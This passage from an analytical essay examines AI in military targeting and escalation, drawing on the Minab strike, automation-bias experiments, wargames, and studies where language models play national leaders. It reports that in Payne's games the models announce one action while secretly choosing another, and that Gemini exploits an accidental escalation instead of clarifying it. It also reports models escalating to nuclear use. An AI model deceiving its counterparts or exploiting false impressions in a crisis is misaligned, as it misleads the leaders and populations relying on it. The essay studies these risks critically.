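People had several chances to catch the mistake. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers should have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Those images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report says an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but in a system that was not connected to the others. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school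 strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

If CNN's sources are right, Minab was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the software flagged a possible problem and people in a hurry dismissed it. AI may still have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster and leaving reviewers with more to check, but nobody has shown that this happened at Minab. The case is also awkward for skeptics, because their argument depends on people catching mistakes.

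Explaining the strike took much longer than carrying it out. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April but held them for further review because the failures went back years, according to an official quoted in a CNN story carried by KEYT. Members of Congress were still demanding the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

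Iran's foreign minister had meanwhile called the strike a calculated assault. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The two countries were already at war, so the strike could not start one. In a standoff, the leaders of a country that had lost a school would have to decide how to respond long before any inquiry reported.

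### What experiments show about trust in machines

The Patriot crews of 2003 are the best-known military example of people accepting a machine's mistake, but accidents can't show how often people do this. To measure that, researchers need to compare people given a faulty adviser with people who have none.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested students in a simple flight simulator. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, only 59% of the students with the aid responded correctly, against 97% of those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% took it, although the gauges contradicted it. Flying expertise did not prevent such errors in a related experiment, in which nearly all of the professional airline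 pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an American researcher on military AI, ran a much larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Respondents judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

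People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the excess trust leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate their ability. The difficulty of the task and the way the researchers described the adviser also affected how people treated the advice.

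When militaries introduce AI, brief training may move people from mild suspicion into the most credulous group. Maven's 100,000 users must include many who know how to operate it but not how it fails. The same may be true of ministers who use a chatbot every day.

However, identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether to go to war. The respondents faced no consequences, and nobody has run such an experiment on heads of government. The evidence is strong for operators who handle many similar cases, moderate for the staff who brief leaders, and weak for the leaders themselves.

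### How advice could shape a decision to fight

*Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review by Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed, sets out the argument linking targeting to escalation. Software filters the information, attaches confidence levels to its recommendations and delivers them quickly, so a leader can look reckless for disagreeing or incompetent for waiting.

In the strait, for example, the president of the state that lost its patrol boat might receive a summary 25 minutes after the shooting. It includes an 85% confidence rating that the other side attacked deliberately, three possible strikes on the missile batteries that joined in, and a warning that the batteries will move within 40 minutes. The president picks one of the strikes.

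The summary omits the angle of the sun at the time of the first shot. The 85% figure comes from a model that engineers trained mostly on exercises, in which the enemy always meant to attack. The 40 minutes is the deadline for hitting those particular batteries, but the president could easily mistake it for the deadline for responding at all.

*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article by three American officers in the National Defense University's journal PRISM, took a similar idea as far as nuclear war. It imagined a clash in the South China Sea in 2024 in which each side has a program that advises its leaders but cannot authorize lethal force. The table traces the scenario.

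| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:35 a.m. | A fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret weapons equipment aboard |
| 4:45 | An American carrier group enters the area |
| 4:47 | American software reports Chinese cyber intrusions, moving satellites, active supply systems and rising power at railgun sites |
| 5:05 | Chinese software reports a surge in American military communications |
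| 5:15 | On their software's advice, American leaders order a show of force |
| 5:20 | On their software's advice, Chinese leaders order a limited preemptive strike |
| Seven seconds later | American software warns that missiles will land in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | Both sides have stopped fighting, and millions are dead |

China had connected its program to non-lethal systems, such as logistics and satellites, which automatically raised their readiness. Most of the activity that alarmed the Americans at 4:47 was therefore precautionary and came from one Chinese program.

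Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack that morning is 1%, and each of the four warning signs is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of an attack by 3^4, or 81, and the probability rises to about 45%. If all four have the same harmless cause, they count as only one sign, and the probability is only about 3%. Software without information about how the Chinese systems were connected could report the higher figure, and leaders would have no way to see the mistake.

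The scenario is fictional, and parts of it are hard to believe. Leaders on both sides accept every recommendation, nobody calls the other capital, and the United States uses nuclear weapons within about an hour of a conventional attack. Price and colleagues say that the exchange would probably not have happened if the programs had advised their users to contact the other side. A skeptic can add that real leaders would think of calling without being prompted by software. That is usually true, although India's officers did not use their hotline to Pakistan after the stray missile of 2022.

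Erskine and Miller (2026) make a more sober version of the argument in *Computer says, "war"*, the introduction to a Cambridge University Press special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. They describe two ways existing AI could influence that decision. Automated self-defense could start a conflict directly, for example when uncrewed vehicles meet or software responds to a cyberattack. Decision-support systems could also supply the predictions and recommendations that leaders act on. They worry that fluent language models will worsen deference to AI, because users may mistake a plausible sentence for a considered judgment.

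Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", but they admit that their case is speculative. Their evidence is indirect. AI already contributes to intelligence analysis, contractors have tested programs that predict attacks, and governments fear falling behind rivals. These facts make it very likely that software will help write leaders' briefings, but they are much weaker evidence of how far leaders will follow that advice.

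### The skeptics' answer

Skeptics doubt that leaders will follow a program's advice when they dislike it. Politicians often reject the views of their own intelligence agencies, and a program can't vote, build alliances in the cabinet or resign in protest as an official can. This argument is persuasive when a program urges war on a reluctant president. It is weaker when the program confirms the leader's fears, as the KGB's VRYAN model tended to do. A cautious leader will probably discount an alarming forecast, while an aggressive one can show it to doubtful colleagues as proof. Software might therefore change the outcome mainly in governments that are already divided.

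Price and colleagues dispute the claim that leaders won't rely on programs they can't understand. They cite the investment firm Man Group, which at first isolated a trading program because its engineers could not explain its trades. The firm adopted the program after test runs made consistent profits, and by 2018 AI was helping to manage more than $12 billion. Price and colleagues also imagine generals explaining to Congress after a defeat that they had left a capable program unused because testing was incomplete.

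The comparison with trading helps the skeptics more. Man Group trusted its program because it had seen the program succeed many times, and Lavender's users had a sample of several hundred cases. A program that warns of war between two nuclear powers would have almost no record of success. Automation bias seems to grow as people repeatedly see a machine be right, so it should be strongest for routine targets and weakest for decisions about war.

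A decision to attack another country usually involves ministers, generals, diplomats and allies over days or weeks, while an officer may approve a target with little discussion. In the Iran war, AI helped carry out an attack that people had already decided on.

Targeting software can still make that choice more attractive. A leader who learns that the military has a thousand targets ready for the first day may expect a quick and easy victory. This would make a deliberate war more likely, which is closer to the first of RAND's pathways than to a flash war. The software's influence would also be hard to detect afterward, because nobody involved would feel that a machine had decided anything.

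The skeptics' most hopeful point is that better information can give leaders more time to decide. According to Albergotti's sources, a closer look at satellite images or an ordinary internet search could have prevented the Minab strike, and software can do both quickly. If staff prepare options in minutes instead of hours, leaders can use the time saved to question them. But the military promotes AI for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

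Governments could choose the slower use for decisions about escalation and keep the fast one for missile defense. Mohammed proposes compulsory human review at escalation thresholds, delays for high-risk decisions, and separate teams to challenge the software's recommendations. Price and colleagues suggest banning programs from recommending strategic attacks and adding pauses before each escalatory step. International rules barely address escalation. Erskine and Miller point out that the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 dealt almost entirely with weapons. A nonbinding document that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 does mention escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

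A government can adopt most of these measures without a treaty, and it would give up little by doing so when its forces can survive a delay. In the strait, an adviser with an hour to question the summary could ask where the 85% came from and what would have to be true for the first shot to be an accident. The batteries would have moved by then, but the president could still retaliate.

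## Wargames and simulated crises with autonomous forces and AI leaders

No flash war has happened, so much of the evidence for the danger comes from games. In some, people command imaginary autonomous forces, and in others, language models play the national leaders. The games are evidence against the predictability claim, because a modest change to a scenario can lead a restrained model to use nuclear weapons. They hardly test the control claim, because the games with AI leaders start after a government has handed its decisions to AI.

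### RAND's game in East Asia

The best-known game with autonomous forces comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It was set in a future crisis in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI-equipped systems. People played the governments. They could adjust how much autonomy their forces had, and they used these settings to signal resolve. China also had a central AI decision-support system called Laoshi.

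The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, published a summary of the moves later that year:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut one of its aircraft carriers off from Laoshi, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. American and Japanese ships exercised near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defenses on full autonomy. China only watched.
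3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine that had a crew, causing the first deaths.
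7. China fired a large missile salvo at the two fleets near the islands. They withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory.

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND lists among its main findings that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves gives that finding little support. The ships' automatic missile defenses, the part of the game most like the drones over the strait, did not escalate the conflict. It widened because the Americans could not understand a blockade that a machine had designed, and because China treated machines as low-stakes targets until the reply killed a submarine crew. The result looks more like an inadvertent war than a flash war, and it does not refute the political-choice claim.

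Governments seem to mind losing machines less than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But the RAND game suggests that if destroying a machine seems safe, governments will do it more often, and each time they may move closer to an incident that kills people. In the strait, that incident would involve the patrol boat, as it involved the submarine in the game.

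RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. This conclusion is plausible, but one game can't establish it, because China also had the more aggressive aims. Even a cautious Chinese AI might have looked dangerous pursuing those aims. The safer arrangement also had the drawback of leaving China to decide when the conflict would escalate. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios.

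Random assignment would help separate such effects, and it is possible even with senior players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The designers randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. The same method could test whether players retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crew, or whether they forgive an attack more readily when they learn that it was a machine's mistake.

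### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented countries. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual assistant training. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences.

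All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, so the tendency was not limited to the earlier models.

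The game that drew the most attention came from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. His *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as leaders of two fictional superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

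In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The game revealed both actions at once. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them.

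The scoring rewarded aggression. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead ended the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces. Threats against cities earned little until one side had reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. Four of the seven scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

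Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three steps more aggressive. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

The table shows how far each model went and how often it won. The win figures exclude games in which a model played itself.

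| Model | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Threats rarely worked. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the other side backed off in the next turn only 27% of the time. When a model launched a tactical nuclear strike or went further, its opponent de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting positions.

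The game's accidental escalations are its closest parallel to a flash war set off by sunlight on a drone's wing. A model could have used its public statement to tell the other side that an escalation was unintended. In Payne's excerpts, models instead look for an advantage in the accident. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that impression to hold its gains.

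### What "95%" counts

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 20 of the 21 games in Payne's study (95%). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 games as well, and people have confused the two results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

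The second count is a little too broad. It includes every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike. The tallies also include accidents. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, and both of its entries in that column are cases where it chose a less extreme action and the game escalated it to all-out war.

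Singer's description of models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time" confuses games with decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had the same independent chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, a 9% chance would be enough for 95% of games to include at least one crossing. That rate would still be alarming in a head of government, but it would mean that players held back in most decisions.

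The finding about deadlines is more useful than the 95% figure. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If it were equally likely to reach that level in both kinds of game, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the whole cause. In one of those scenarios, the players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".

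### The rules or the models

A critic could attribute most of these results to the game's rules. A player who conceded lost territory at once, and no settlement was available that both sides could count as a success. Deaths did not affect the score. An all-out attack on the enemy's cities could win unless the other side launched one in the same turn. A model that understood the game well would therefore have had good reason to escalate and no reason to apologize.

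League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer some evidence for the skeptical case. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they expected their AI models to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute into a crisis and let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

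They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and its freely written moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They suggest a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Others blame the training data, which contain much more writing about nuclear coercion than about calming a crisis.

Payne's results suggest that both the rules and the models matter. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from the models. But GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently across scenarios, which a fixed disposition can't explain.

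League and Dawson's result is less reassuring than it may sound. Governments in a crisis have goals, many of which could fairly be described as "settle the dispute on our terms." A staff officer who asked a model for options would probably include the goal in the request.

### People and models in the same crisis

Payne's study had no human players, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. Payne compared the models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Leaders in those decades faced real consequences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of playing a game.

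Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made a fairer comparison by giving national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The first version of the study had 107 experts and a later version had 214. People and models agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their answers. The models also failed to reproduce the differences between individual players. This is better evidence of a gap between models and people than the King's games, though the models are now old and the gap is much smaller than the headlines about the King's study implied.

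People escalate in games too. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes crisis games in which a war threatened to become regional, and most participants felt pulled to escalate although they expected to gain little by it. League and Dawson also think games give human players a strong bias toward action that they don't have in reality. A model that escalates in a game may partly be imitating human players, since it learned from human writing.

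### From players to advisers

Payne does not dispute Singer's point that leaders will keep launch decisions for themselves, but he worries that similar models will help select targets, assess how a crisis is escalating and draft messages to the other side. Import AI raised the same worry by asking what happens when everyone has an AI adviser and the advisers are aggressive.

The study closest to that role is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, the company that the Pentagon hired for its Thunderforge planning software. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers asked eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action to a named country. They asked every question five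 times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: doing nothing, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended one of the two nuclear options, compared with the 40% expected from choosing at random. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

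These figures are far below 95%, partly because a game contains many decisions. If two players each used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of their decisions, and the decisions were independent, at least one of them would do so in about 45% of games as long as Payne's. Scoring probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and gave no points for it.

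The advice was also unstable. When researchers asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when given sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a sound reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

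Skeptics can cite this in their favor. A military that tested such an adviser would notice that it gave a different answer when asked again, and the predictability claim implies that the military would then keep it away from serious decisions. But an officer in a hurry asks once and sees one confident answer. Automation bias makes it more likely that the next few people up the chain of command will accept that answer.

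Asking a model the same question several times reduces noise but not bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. If five members of a president's staff consult the same model, any disagreement between them may be noise and any agreement may be the model's bias repeated, so the president does not have five independent opinions.

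Such studies therefore can't give the probability that a crisis becomes a war. They are more useful for finding which details of a request change the advice, and a deadline seems to be one of them. In the strait crisis, the summary that reached the president said the missile batteries would move in 40 minutes. Before relying on the software's recommendations, the staff could ask it the same question without the deadline, and then again with the goal of getting both navies home.
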